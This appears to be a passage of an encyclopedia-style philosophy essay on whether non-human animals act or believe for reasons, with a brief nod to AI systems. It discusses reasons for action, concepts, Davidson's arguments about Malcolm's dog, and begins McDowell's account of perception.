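# Whether animals and AI systems can act for reasons

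## What it means to act or believe for a reason

To act for a reason is to do something in light of some consideration, as when a person takes an umbrella because it is raining. To believe for a reason is to believe something on the basis of evidence. Adult humans routinely do both. Philosophers disagree about whether any other creature does either. Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent needs concepts, the ability to think about its reasons, or a language to state them in.

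Aristotle, Aquinas, Descartes and Kant all held that rationality sets humans apart from other animals. *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó, 2023) lists Wilfrid Sellars, Donald Davidson, John McDowell and Christine Korsgaard among the more recent philosophers who agree, and describes the view as still dominant in philosophy. Comparative psychologists, who study animal minds by experiment, readily call animal behaviour rational. The disagreement is partly about words, because "rational" and "reason" each have several meanings. The same ambiguity affects the question of whether AI systems are rational.

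### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

Suppose a fire breaks out in a block of flats. A tenant smells smoke and leaves, her dog leaves, and a sprinkler switches on in the hallway. "Because of the fire" is a fair answer when someone asks for the reason in each case, but it means something different each time.

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or a belief, whether or not anyone notices it. For example, the fact that a building is on fire counts in favour of a tenant's leaving it (*Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, by Niederl and Virányi (2026), also uses this example). Philosophers call this link between the fact and the response the favouring relation. It holds even if the tenant is asleep and unaware of the fire. A normative reason can also be outweighed. If a child is alone in the next flat, the tenant has a reason to stay a minute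 longer, and what she ought to do depends on how the two facts weigh against each other. According to Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way's *Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, normative reasons explain what someone ought to do and are what a person should pay attention to when deciding.

It seems obvious that the fire counts in favour of the dog's leaving too, and some theories of normative reasons make this easy to accept. On a simple desire-based theory, a fact is a reason for an agent to do something if it helps explain why doing it would achieve something the agent wants, and the dog presumably wants not to get hurt. On a value-based theory, the action has to achieve something good, and the dog's survival is good. But some philosophers define a normative reason as a premise of good reasoning, or hold that a fact can be a reason for someone only if it could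 move them through sound deliberation. On these views, if dogs do not deliberate, the fire is not a reason for the dog to leave.

Such philosophers have a fallback, which they developed for a human case. Mark Schroeder imagines Nate, who loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones. A surprise party is waiting for him at home. That looks like a reason for him to go home, but he cannot go home for that reason, because knowing about the party would spoil it. One reply is that the party is not a reason for Nate at all, although it makes it good for him to go home and gives his friends a reason to send him there. Similarly, the fire may not be a reason for the dog to go outside, although it makes it good for the dog to be outside and gives the tenant a reason to call it out. The sprinkler is a clearer case. It wants nothing, and nothing is good or bad for it. The risk of fire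 gives the landlord a reason to install it, but gives the sprinkler no reason to do anything.

A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent acts. The tenant's motivating reason is that the building is on fire, so the fact that favours her leaving is also what moves her to leave. If the "smoke" was steam from a neighbour's shower, nothing favours her leaving, but she still leaves in the light of a supposed fire. Alvarez and Way illustrate this with Othello, who wrongly believes that Desdemona has been unfaithful and kills her for it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a falsehood should be called a "reason" or only an "apparent reason", but they agree that Othello acted in the light of her supposed infidelity.

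An explanatory reason is anything that explains why something happened. For example, a sprinkler switched on because heat broke the glass bulb that kept its valve shut. The heat explains why the sprinkler switched on, but it is not the sprinkler's reason for anything. Many reasons are merely explanatory in this way, including some that explain people's actions. Perhaps the tenant ran at the first whiff of smoke because a fire in her childhood left her nervous. Her nerves explain why she ran, but "I am nervous" is not the consideration she acted on.

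An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives a subtler case, in which John punches Peter after finding out that Peter has betrayed him. John is moved by the betrayal, which is a fact about Peter. John's knowledge of the betrayal also explains the punch, but that is a fact about John, and it isn't what he is punching Peter for.

So the tenant has a motivating reason, the sprinkler has none, and whether the dog has one is in dispute. Melis and Monsó sort explanations of behaviour into levels. When someone catches a ball, a sub-personal explanation describes what her neurons and muscles do, and a supra-personal one might describe how natural selection equipped humans for catching. Only a personal-level explanation includes her own view, which is that she saw the ball coming and wanted to catch it. Motivating reasons belong to this level because they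 are considerations that the agent has. The dog's muscles contracted, and evolution may have left dogs prone to run from smoke, but we can't tell from either fact whether the dog left because, from its point of view, something was burning.

### Acting in accordance with a reason and acting for it

Suppose the tenant doesn't notice the fire, because she has a blocked nose and headphones on, but leaves anyway to catch a film. It is only luck that she does what the fire gives her reason to do. She acts in accordance with the reason but not for it. Alvarez and Way give the example of a corrupt finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason to introduce it, but the minister does so because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

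Someone can know of a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The tenant might notice the fire and still leave only because the film starts in ten minutes. Davidson built an influential argument on cases like this one. An agent can have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them, and he concluded that the reason she acts on must be a cause of her action. Dependence on the fact is not enough either. The sprinkler would not release water without the fire, so if dependence were enough, the sprinkler would be acting for a reason. The fact must produce the behaviour in a particular way, and most of the philosophical work goes into stating what that way is.

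A person can act because of a fact and still respond to it in the wrong way. Julia Markovits describes someone who runs into a burning house because a child is inside, but does so expecting praise and a reward. In one sense this person acts for the reason that the child is inside, but they do not respond to the child's danger as the moral reason it is. Some philosophers think the rescuer lacks a desire for the child to be safe for the child's own sake. Others think the rescuer lacks a kind of knowledge, either that the child's danger is a reason or of how to treat it as one. The difference could matter a lot for animals, because a dog might well have the desire but lack the knowledge.

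### Believing for a reason

Before the tenant leaves, she smells smoke and comes to believe that the building is on fire. The smell is evidence, and evidence for a claim is a normative reason to believe it. Niederl and Virányi assume that reasons for belief and reasons for action do not differ deeply in kind, and Alvarez and Way are inclined to agree. They point out that an upcoming election can be a reason both to register to vote and to fear that things will get worse, and the election seems to be related to the action and the fear in the same way.

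The other distinctions also apply to beliefs. The tenant's motivating reason for her belief is the smell, because she bases the belief on it. A belief can also have a merely explanatory reason. *Normative Reasons*, a book by Artūrs Logins, gives an example in its chapter *Stage setting*: growing up in a religious environment may be the reason why someone believes in God. The upbringing would then explain the belief, even if the person does not base the belief on it.

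A person can also believe what the evidence supports without believing it because of that evidence. Suppose the tenant smells smoke but ignores it, and believes that the building is on fire because her horoscope predicted a blaze. The smell of smoke supports her belief, but she does not base her belief on it. Melis and Monsó therefore require a rational belief to be both supported by the subject's evidence and based on that evidence. The subject does not simply decide what counts as evidence or what it supports, and can be wrong about both.

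Melis and Monsó then distinguish two ways of believing for a reason. Unreflective responsiveness is sensitivity to evidence without any scrutiny of it. Their example is a gazelle that finds a waterhole quiet and takes it to be safe, then hears a rustle in the bushes and takes it to be unsafe. Reflective responsiveness requires the subject to identify the evidence as evidence and assess it in thought. A tenant who coughs and makes for the stairs responds unreflectively, like the gazelle, while one who stops, wonders whether somebody has burnt the toast, and decides that the smell is too strong for toast responds reflectively. Melis and Monsó think that many animals are clearly capable of unreflective responsiveness, but they expect this not to impress sceptics, since strict opponents of animal rationality count only the reflective kind as rationality.

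### Two senses of "concept"

The claim that animals lack concepts recurs throughout this debate, and whether it is plausible depends on what a concept is. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, start from the fairly uncontroversial view that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts and are crucial to categorising, inferring, remembering, learning and deciding. There is little agreement about concepts beyond this.

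In the weaker sense, having a concept means being able to sort things and tell them apart. A dog has a concept of smoke in this sense if it reliably distinguishes smoke from steam and treats new instances like old ones. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is a further question whether the dog's sorting involves abstract representations, which go beyond what it can represent perceptually. Some theorists also require the animal to process concepts in a way that goes beyond perception.

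The stronger sense comes from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who proposed the generality constraint in 1982. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. If the tenant can think that the kitchen is on fire and that the bedroom is cold, she can also think that the kitchen is cold and that the bedroom is on fire. This is because a thought has parts, and grasping a part is an ability the thinker can use in other thoughts. A dog for which smoke is only ever a trigger for running could sort smoke from steam without error, and so have the concept in the weaker sense. But it couldn't combine smoke with anything else it knows, so it would have no concept of smoke in Evans's sense.

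Philosophers disagree about how much recombining the constraint should demand. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for Evans's strong version and offers a new argument for a weaker one. Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, separates several versions, rejects some as badly motivated, and argues that the rest are compatible with invertebrates having concepts. If he is right, the constraint gives no reason to deny that dogs can act for reasons. McDowell uses "conceptual" more narrowly, so that only a subject who can respond to reasons "as such" has conceptual capacities. He can therefore deny that dogs have conceptual capacities while accepting that they can sort things and recombine thoughts about them.

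### Five strengths of the sophistication requirement

The sophistication requirement is the claim that acting or believing for a reason requires concepts, reflection or language. The table lists five versions of it, from weakest to strongest. The two weakest require none of these things and serve as a baseline.

| Strength | To act for a reason, it must be the case that... | In the burning building |
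|---|---|---|
| One | the behaviour tracks the facts | The sprinkler passes |
| Two | the agent's representation of the facts and its goal explain the behaviour | The dog passes if it left because it smelled smoke and wanted to get away |
| Three | the representation consists of recombinable concepts | The dog passes only if it can use the parts of that thought in other thoughts |
| Four | the agent responds to the fact as a reason | The tenant passes if she takes the fire to favour leaving, and leaves because of that |
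| Five | the agent can state the reason | The tenant passes if she can answer "Why did you leave?" |

The ordering is meant to make the explanation easier to follow, and some philosophers would deny that the strengths can be reached one at a time. On McDowell's use of "conceptual", for example, nobody reaches strength three without also reaching strength four.

Hardly anyone in the debate about animals would settle for strength one, because too many things meet it. Melis and Monsó discuss a notion of rationality on which an efficient pattern of behaviour counts as rational. Starlings satisfy it because they walk to food that is very close and fly to food that is further away, which gets them the most energy for their effort. A digestive system could satisfy it too. Daniel Dennett's proposal, that behaviour is intentional if it helps to describe it in terms of beliefs and desires, includes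 the thermostat, with its "belief" about the temperature of the room and its "desire" to keep it within limits. One can likewise say that the sprinkler "believes" there is a fire, but the heat and the glass bulb already explain everything it does.

Those who argue that animals can act for reasons usually have strength two in mind. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that an intentional agent can act for reasons of its own even if its abilities are tied to particular contexts and it does not conceptualise its reasons. This separates strength two from strengths three and four. Her claim is about action, and she allows that having reasons may well seem to require conceptual abilities if we consider only perception and belief. Hans-Johann Glock draws the line a little differently in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019). He distinguishes the ability to act for reasons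 from the capacity to reflect on them, and credits the higher animals with the first.

Under Niederl and Virányi's definition of strength four, a subject is reflectively responsive to a reason if and only if it cognises the reason as favouring some response and responds that way, or tries to, because of this. A tenant who recognises that the fire favours leaving, but leaves to see the film, does not qualify. Paul Boghossian, who defends a demanding view of inference, admits that hardly any adult explicitly applies the concept of favouring when responding to reasons. Niederl and Virányi therefore count a subject as cognising a reason in this way if the facts competently attract it towards the response they favour. It is debatable how much of strength four this weaker requirement preserves, and a dog seems much closer to meeting it than to meeting the original.

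Philosophers often fail to distinguish strength five from strength four, understandably, since a single answer can seem to show both. Melis and Monsó imagine Bill, who believes that a rail strike will not go ahead. Asked why, he says he heard on the radio that the workers' demands have been met. He picks out the relevant evidence, leaving aside, say, the weather forecast, and shows that he understands how it bears on the strike. He also seems to rely on a thought about his own thought, of the form "I believe this because of that", and many philosophers hold that such thoughts require language. Melis and Monsó reply that one can assess evidence without such thoughts. If so, a creature could reach strength four without language.

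Authors often move from one strength to another without saying so. Geert Keil collected the hedges from two papers on animal minds, among them "only in an attenuated sense", "not in a full-blown sense" and "reason in the fullest sense". Such phrases qualify the claim that an animal has an ability, but seldom specify which part of the ability it lacks. Definitions can also introduce an unannounced shift. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, define practical reason as a general human capacity for working out through reflection what to do. The definition suits their purposes, but applying it to animals would rule them out from the start. Niederl and Virányi contrast merely acting in accordance with reasons with responding to them, and then explain responding in terms of strength four. This omits a dog that leaves because of the smoke but never takes the smoke to favour anything.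 Such a dog does more than act in accordance with a reason, but does not respond to one in their sense.

### The sceptic's argument

With the strengths apart, the case against animals is short:

1. To act for a reason, an agent must respond to a fact as a reason (strength four) or be able to state the reason (strength five).
2. Non-human animals do neither.
3. So non-human animals do not act for reasons.

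A parallel argument applies to belief. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The conclusion is also more modest than it sounds, because a sceptic can grant that the dog smelled smoke, wanted to get away and left because of both, and can even grant that it has concepts it can recombine. The sceptic denies that this amounts to leaving *for the reason that* the building is on fire.

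Glock and Hurley reject the first premise. Young children are a problem for it, since they seem to act for reasons well before they can represent a fact as counting in favour of anything. Adults are a problem too, at least if the premise requires an agent to have the reason in mind at the time. Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner that had lost all thrust, said afterwards that he had not been thinking of the lives at stake, and suggested that doing so would have distracted him. The sceptic will answer that Sullenberger, unlike the dog, could have thought about them. But then the premise is about what an agent is able to do, and the sceptic has to explain why an unused ability should determine what someone is acting for.

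Melis and Monsó dispute the second premise. They argue that some animals may be able to judge how good their own evidence is, and that doing so is already a way of responding to it as evidence. Niederl and Virányi read sceptics such as Alvarez as making two separate demands of anyone who argues this way. The first is to show that an animal could grasp a favouring relation at all. The second is to say when its behaviour would justify concluding that it had. The second demand is hard to meet even for someone who has met the first, because an animal that merely responds to a fact may behave exactly like one that responds to it as a reason.

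Praise and blame depend on whether animals can act for reasons, because people seem to earn credit for doing the right thing only when they do it for the right reason. In Kant's terms, an action like the reward-seeker's rescue lacks moral worth. If no animal acts for reasons, a dog deserves no moral credit for dragging a child out of a fire and no blame for biting one. Moral standing, meaning whether a creature matters morally in its own right, depends on the answer only under some theories. Wilcox (2017), in *The Agency Account of Moral Status*, makes the capacity to act on motivating reasons both necessary and sufficient for moral standing, so animals would have none if the sceptic were right. He avoids this conclusion by requiring little more than strength two. On his account, agency takes beliefs, desires and consciousness but no reflection on one's reasons, and every sentient animal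 has it. A philosopher who bases moral standing on the capacity to suffer can accept the sceptic's whole argument and still object to how people treat animals.

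## Describing a dog's action by what the dog thinks

At strength two, a dog acts for a reason if its goal and its representation of the facts explain what it does. People often explain a dog's behavior this way, for example by saying that it is scratching at the door because it thinks someone is outside. Such an explanation can be literally true only if a creature without language can think that something is so. Much of the debate about whether it can goes back to an example in Norman Malcolm's "Thoughtless Brutes" (1973).

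### Malcolm's dog

A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple. The dog misses the turn, paws at the oak's trunk and barks into its branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm saw nothing wrong with saying so.

He distinguished between thinking that something is so and having the thought that it is so. Someone coming downstairs in the dark may put her foot down hard for a step that isn't there. She thought there was another step, but the thought "there is another step" need not have crossed her mind. Having a thought is an event, as when an idea suddenly strikes someone, while thinking that something is so is more like a disposition that can show in what a person does.

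Descartes took speech to be the only certain sign of thought, and concluded from animals' lack of speech that they have no thought. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains, Malcolm replied that Descartes considered only thoughts that occur as mental events. Perhaps no dog ever entertains the thought that the cat is in the tree, but for Malcolm that is no reason to doubt that a dog thinks the cat is in the tree. Others argue that animals do have thoughts as mental events, and cite as evidence insight learning, in which an animal seems to solve a problem all at once.

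Given this distinction, we can say that the dog is barking because it thinks the cat is up the oak, without claiming that the dog silently says so to itself. But Malcolm's case relies heavily on how people ordinarily talk, and people talk loosely, as when a driver says that her car thinks a door is open.

In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson retells the story with a squirrel in place of the cat. He admits that it is easy to credit the dog with a belief about where the squirrel is, but he also has a weaker intuition that ascribing beliefs to dogs seems anthropomorphic. In that paper and in "Rational Animals" (1982), he tries to show that the weaker intuition deserves more respect than it gets. He argues partly from what the content of the dog's belief would have to be, and partly from what it takes to have any beliefs.

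### Which description of the tree is the dog's?

Suppose the oak is also the tallest thing in the yard. Does the dog think that the cat is in the oak, or that the cat is in the tallest thing in the yard? For a person, these can be different beliefs. Sam may believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did, if Sam doesn't know they are the same man. Philosophers call such statements about belief opaque, meaning that replacing one expression with another that refers to the same thing can make a true statement false. This happens because the statement conveys how Sam thinks of Franklin as well as whom Sam is thinking about.

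Davidson's argument from content can be put in five steps:

1. To ascribe a belief is to say how the believer thinks of things, so swapping co-referring words can make the ascription false.
2. What a belief is about depends on many other beliefs. Nobody has a belief about a cat without a large stock of true beliefs about cats.
3. Only speech could give us adequate grounds for choosing one description over another, or for ascribing the large stock of beliefs.
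4. The dog does not speak.
5. So we are not justified in ascribing to the dog the belief that the cat is in the oak, or any other particular belief.

The conclusion is about what we are justified in saying. John Searle and Colin McGinn read Davidson as going further, inferring that the dog has no beliefs because nobody can verify which ones it has. They object that the dog could have beliefs even if we can't prove what they are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Davidson denied relying on any such principle and meant the point about descriptions only to weaken our confidence.

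David Armstrong disputes the first step. De dicto ascriptions are meant to capture the believer's own way of thinking, while de re ascriptions only pick out what the belief is about. When a parent says that a baby thinks the remote control is under the cushion, nobody supposes that the baby thinks of it as a remote control. Armstrong holds that we ordinarily talk about animals this way too. "The cat", "up" and "the oak" are our words for two things and a relation between them, and the dog has its own concepts for all three, whatever those are like. On this reading, it doesn't matter that the oak is also the tallest thing in the yard.

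Some descriptions also probably fit what a dog thinks better than others. Crary (2012) points out in *Dogs and Concepts* that her dog may well believe that they are walking on a street, but not that the street is named after a famous US president. This rules out some descriptions but leaves several others.

The second step is a problem for Armstrong because it casts doubt even on the claim that the dog's belief is about a cat. Davidson holds that a belief about cats requires "endless true beliefs" about them, such as that cats are solid objects that last through changes, that they are animals, and that they can move by themselves. No single one of these beliefs is required, but he thinks that without a great many of them, we aren't entitled to say that the dog's belief is about a cat rather than a cat's surface, a cat appearance, or a brief stage in a cat's history.

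Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore reply that this argument proves too much. No two people share all their background beliefs about cats, so on a radical version of the view no two people could have a belief about the same cat. Davidson could retreat to a milder version that requires only a good deal of overlap between people's background beliefs. But then he has to say how much overlap is enough and why a dog falls short, given that it presumably expects cats to run, climb, scratch and go on existing behind a hedge. David Finkelstein's "Holism and Animal Minds" (2007) also criticizes Davidson's case. One can agree that no belief has its content in isolation without agreeing that it must be accompanied by general beliefs of the kind people put into words. The dog's belief about the oak might get its content from what the dog sees, wants, remembers and is about to do.

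The third step looks the most vulnerable, because it is partly a claim about what experiments could find. Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and José Bermúdez argue that we can choose between descriptions by studying which differences an animal responds to. Suppose the cat often escapes up telegraph poles and the dog barks up these in the same way. Then "tree" attributes too much to the dog, and "tall thing that cats climb" is closer. We can also stipulate that our words mean no more than the tests support. Bermúdez adds a theory of what determines a belief's content. Roughly, a true belief leads an animal to act in ways that satisfy its desires, so we can identify a belief by asking what would have to be true for the resulting behaviour to succeed. Pawing at the oak makes sense as a way to reach the cat only if the cat is up the oak. One episode could never distinguish "in the oak" from "in the tallest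 thing in the yard", since the behaviour would succeed under either description, but observing the dog in a second yard with a short oak and a tall shed might.

Melis and Monsó accept that animals' concepts may differ from the ones we use to describe them, but think that, with careful empirical work, our descriptions can still reliably track what the animals think. Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), questions why speech should be the only admissible evidence of belief. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, even though rashes can have other causes and some people with the disease never get one. Sensible and predictable behaviour can likewise be evidence of belief without being conclusive. Roskies also asks whether human beliefs always have the definite content that Davidson demands of a dog's. Someone who believes that there is "something wrong with the boiler" may be unable to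 say which parts she would count as the boiler and which as the pipes.

None of this gives the exact words for what the dog thinks, and some of Davidson's critics believe that nothing will. Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), thinks that Davidson's observations lead to an intermediate position, in which we can ascribe thoughts to animals, but only simple ones. Even then there is a mismatch, because verbs such as "believes" have connections to other concepts that go well beyond anything in the animal's behaviour. Searle's examples suggest which thoughts are not simple enough. He thinks that no creature without language can think about money, marriage, the days of the week, or what happened before it was born, but Malcolm's dog can be wrong about the oak without thinking about any of these.

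Jacob Beck, in "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" (2013), suggests that animal thoughts may be hard to put into words because of their format. A sentence is made of separate words, but an animal might represent a distance more like the way a column of mercury represents temperature. A higher column stands for a higher temperature, and no part of it stands for a subject or a verb. Any sentence we use for such a state will be more precise than the state in some respects and less precise in others. This would explain why our descriptions of a dog's thought always seem slightly wrong, without giving us any reason to doubt that the dog has one.

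The argument from content therefore works best against someone who claims to know exactly how the dog thinks of the oak. It needs a very strong version of its second step to work against someone who claims only that the dog has a belief about where the cat is and that our sentence roughly describes that belief.

### From belief to the concept of belief

Davidson's main argument is more ambitious, since its conclusion is that a creature without language has no beliefs, however roughly we describe them. It is about propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so. Roskies reconstructs it as follows:

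1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has a language.
4. So a creature with any propositional attitudes has a language.

If this is right, the dog neither believes that the cat is up the oak nor wants to catch the cat. The argument is valid, and few of its critics dispute the first step. It's hard to see what it would mean for a creature with no beliefs to want to catch a cat.

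Davidson defends the second step by appealing to surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, and you empty it and are surprised to find no coin. Davidson thinks this kind of surprise requires you to realise that your belief was false, and not just to feel a jolt. You can't realise this without some idea of a belief as something that can be true or false. He also thinks that a creature that could never be surprised in this way would have no beliefs.

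Davidson holds that a creature can have beliefs only if it can be mistaken, and that being mistaken requires some grasp of the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. Misfiring behaviour alone does not meet this requirement. Male wasps, for example, try to mate with the lip of the hammer orchid, which resembles a female wasp. This does the wasp no good, but it leaves open whether the wasp is mistaken about anything.

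Peter Carruthers, Michael Tye and Searle all reject the second step. They agree that beliefs must be open to revision in light of evidence, but deny that a creature has to know that it is revising them. Carruthers argues that even surprise requires no thoughts about beliefs. On his account, a mechanism in the brain compares two contents, that there is a coin in the pocket and that there is no coin in the pocket. When they conflict, the mechanism makes the person more alert, widens her eyes, and turns her attention to the pocket. Being surprised is being aware of these changes. The mechanism needs access to what she believed, but she need not think about having believed it. A dog that looked up and saw the cat in the maple could be surprised in the same way.

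Searle makes a related point with a cat that is hunting a bird. The bird hides in a tree, where the cat can no longer see or smell it, and the cat stays crouched in case it comes out again. *From Practical Knowledge to Forms of Life* (Castañón Schroder, 2025), a master's thesis, reports that Searle finds the crouching unintelligible unless the cat believes the bird is still in the tree. Whether this belief is correct depends on where the bird is. The cat doesn't need the words "true" and "false" to have a representation that someone else can evaluate with them.

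To support the third step, Davidson argues that the concept of belief involves the idea of objective truth, that things are a certain way whatever anyone thinks. He suggests that a creature could get this idea only by comparing its own view of the world with someone else's, which he calls triangulation. For example, two speakers who find that they disagree about a tree come to see it as something either of them can be wrong about. Triangulation involves ascribing beliefs to the other party, which he thinks requires language.

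Roskies replies that triangulation doesn't seem to require speech, since two creatures might triangulate by acting together on the same object. She also doubts that triangulation could produce the idea of an objective world, because you have to regard the other creature as part of the outside world before you can check your view against its view. Robert Lurz points out that Davidson relies here on the argument from content, which shows at most that ascribing beliefs to animals is unjustified. People ascribe beliefs to animals all the time anyway, so it is clearly possible. For all Davidson has shown, then, a chimpanzee without language could ascribe beliefs to another chimpanzee. Its ascriptions might be unjustified, but triangulating requires only the ability to make them. Whether chimpanzees do ascribe beliefs to each other remains controversial.

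Castañón Schroder suspects that the argument is only trivially true. If language provides a standard of truth because speakers use it to put forward beliefs as true, then Davidson has defined belief by its role in a human practice. Of course a dog doesn't have beliefs in that sense, but it might still have them in a broader sense or in a form of its own.

Bermúdez accepts something close to the third step but still allows that dogs have beliefs. He argues that thinking about a thought requires a sentence that expresses it, since otherwise the thinker has nothing to hold in mind, and he concludes that animals cannot think about thoughts. But he allows that they can think about cats and trees, because he doesn't accept that a believer must have the concept of belief.

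Roskies's central objection is that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and no single meaning makes both the second and the third step true. Developmental psychologists often credit a child with the concept only when she passes a false-belief test, which requires her to recognise that someone else represents the world as different from how it is. Many of them say children pass at around four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone would deny that they have beliefs, so on this meaning the second step is false. Some experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If those experiments are right, the second step might survive, but the third would be false.

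Davidson probably meant something less demanding, such as appreciating that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, and he treats surprise as the sign of this. Roskies therefore turns to experiments on surprise, including one by Karen Wynn (1992) with infants as young as five months. The infants watched two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign that an event has violated an infant's expectations. If this counts as surprise, then surprise does not require language, and the third step is false on this meaning too.

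A defender of Davidson can answer that long looking shows only that the infants registered a mismatch, not that they realised they had been wrong, which was supposed to be the important part of surprise. That seems a fair point about the experiment, but the defender now has to justify the second step by explaining why every creature with beliefs must be capable of this richer kind of surprise. Carruthers's mechanism revises beliefs without it. The main argument looks persuasive mostly because the second step is plausible on an undemanding meaning of "surprise" and the third step is plausible on a demanding one.

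### Can the dog think that a cat is chasing it?

Someone who rejects both of Davidson's arguments can still doubt that the dog's thought resembles the sentence we use to describe it. "The cat is up the oak" has parts, and a speaker who understands it can use those parts in other sentences. Fodor, Stephen Stich and Carruthers think the dog's belief has a similar structure. On their view, to say that the dog believes the cat is up the oak is to say that the dog's brain contains a state that plays the causal role of a belief and has parts standing for the cat, the oak and the relation between them. Because everyday psychology predicts animals' behaviour so well, they think animals probably have such states, unless further evidence suggests otherwise.

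Elisabeth Camp accepts this account of everyday psychology but doubts that many animals meet its requirements. She relies on Evans's generality constraint, which requires a thinker to be able to recombine the parts of its thoughts. If a dog can think that it is chasing a cat, and this thought has parts, then the dog should also be able to think that a cat is chasing it. Perhaps no dog can think that. If so, the dog's state isn't made up of a concept of chasing and concepts of the two animals. It might be a single unstructured state that sets off a chase.

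The example doesn't clearly show that dogs are unable to recombine the parts of their thoughts. Some dogs run away when cats chase them, which suggests that they somehow represent a cat chasing a dog, although a sceptic would say that a different unstructured state causes the running. A dog might also never have a thought because it has no use for it. Many people have never wondered whether their kettle is older than their neighbour's bicycle, but that doesn't show that they lack the concepts. To show that a dog lacks the ability, one would need a case in which the recombined thought would be useful to the dog and the dog still fails to act on it.

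Carruthers thinks that even invertebrates can meet the versions of the constraint worth keeping, and he has a point. A creature that can use each of its concepts in several different thoughts seems to have concepts, even if it can't combine them in every way. Martin Giurfa and colleagues (2001) ran a relevant experiment with honeybees. The bees flew into a coloured entry room and then chose a corridor. One group learned to take the corridor that matched the colour of the room, and another learned to take the one that did not. When the experimenters replaced the colours with smells, the first group chose the matching smell and the second chose the different one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard not to conclude that the bees had grasped a rule such as "pick the same feature" and transferred it.

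This is evidence that whatever represents sameness in the bee doesn't depend on any particular colour. It falls well short of Evans's full requirement, because choosing a corridor is a single task and a bee might be unable to use sameness for anything else. Such evidence comes in degrees, and Camp and Carruthers disagree partly about what degree is enough to call something a "concept".

If some of an animal's states work like a column of mercury, as Beck suggests they might, they have no separate parts to recombine. Failing the constraint would then show only that these states are not conceptual, and the animal might still use them to decide where to go. Robert Stalnaker goes further and denies that everyday ascriptions are about internal structure at all. If "the dog thinks the cat is up the oak" were a hypothesis about the parts of a brain state, someone who said it while watching the dog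 would be speculating wildly, and she doesn't seem to be. On Stalnaker's view, her statement could be true whether or not Camp is right.

### What the explanation explains

We have three reasons to say that the dog is barking because it thinks the cat is up the oak, and not just that the chase made it bark. First, the cat isn't in the oak, so a cat there can't be what keeps the dog at the trunk. Second, the dog keeps barking long after the cat has gone out of sight. Third, the explanation helps us predict what the dog will do in other circumstances. If the dog sees the cat in the maple, it should move there. If somebody leads the dog indoors and lets it out a minute later, it may well go back to the oak.

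These expectations depend on what the dog wants as much as on what it thinks. Jonathan Bennett, in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, insists that what an animal thinks affects its behaviour only in combination with what it wants. A dog that had lost interest in cats could think there was one up the oak and still go to sleep under the tree. Bennett also holds that we may infer a belief from behaviour only if the belief is meant to explain that behaviour, just as we infer a blown fuse because it would explain why the lights went out.

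Davidson accepts that we may go on explaining what animals do by ascribing beliefs and desires they don't have. This is in tension with his view that the reason for which an agent acts must be among the causes of the action, since a belief the dog doesn't have cannot cause it to paw at the trunk. If Davidson is right about belief, then "because it thinks the cat is up the oak" is a useful way to predict what the dog will do, much like saying that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold, and the dog doesn't reach strength two.

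If the replies to Davidson succeed, the dog reaches strength two, because its goal and its representation of where the cat is explain the barking even though the dog is wrong about where the cat is. Whether it also reaches strength three depends on the dispute between Camp and Carruthers. The "because it thinks" explanation doesn't settle that question, since it works equally well if the dog's thought has no parts that the dog can recombine.

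The explanation doesn't support strength four. It mentions a cat and an oak, but it doesn't imply that the dog takes the cat's being up there to count in favour of barking. It also doesn't require the dog to state anything, so strength five is not at issue. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that animals can have intentions but can't express them. In her view, a cat stalking a bird has an intention, but its movements don't express it.

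Suppose the dog has a motivating reason at strength two. Saying what that reason is still raises two difficulties. First, the cat is not up the oak, so if reasons have to be facts, the dog has no such fact to act on. The same problem arises for people who act on a mistake. Second, if our sentence only approximates what the dog thinks, it also only approximates the dog's reason. "That the cat is up the oak" may be too specific in some ways and not specific enough in others. The approximation is still good enough for most purposes, such as telling an owner which tree to look under for her dog.

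## McDowell on rational perception and animal perception

Malcolm's dog sees a cat run across the yard, and what the dog sees explains where it goes. John McDowell, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, accepts this but thinks the dog's seeing differs in kind from that of a person watching the same chase. His argument in *Mind and World* (1994) starts with a puzzle about how perception can give a human being a reason to believe anything.

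### How seeing can justify believing

Suppose a woman looks out of her window, sees a cat on the lawn, and comes to believe that it is there. Light from the cat reached her eyes and set off nerve impulses, which led to the belief. This explains how the belief came about, but a cause need not be a reason. A knock on the head could also make someone believe there is a cat on the lawn, without giving them any reason to believe it. Yet if somebody asks the woman why she thinks there is a cat outside, "I can see it" seems a good answer. McDowell wants to know how an experience can be something the world causes in her and also give her a reason for her belief.

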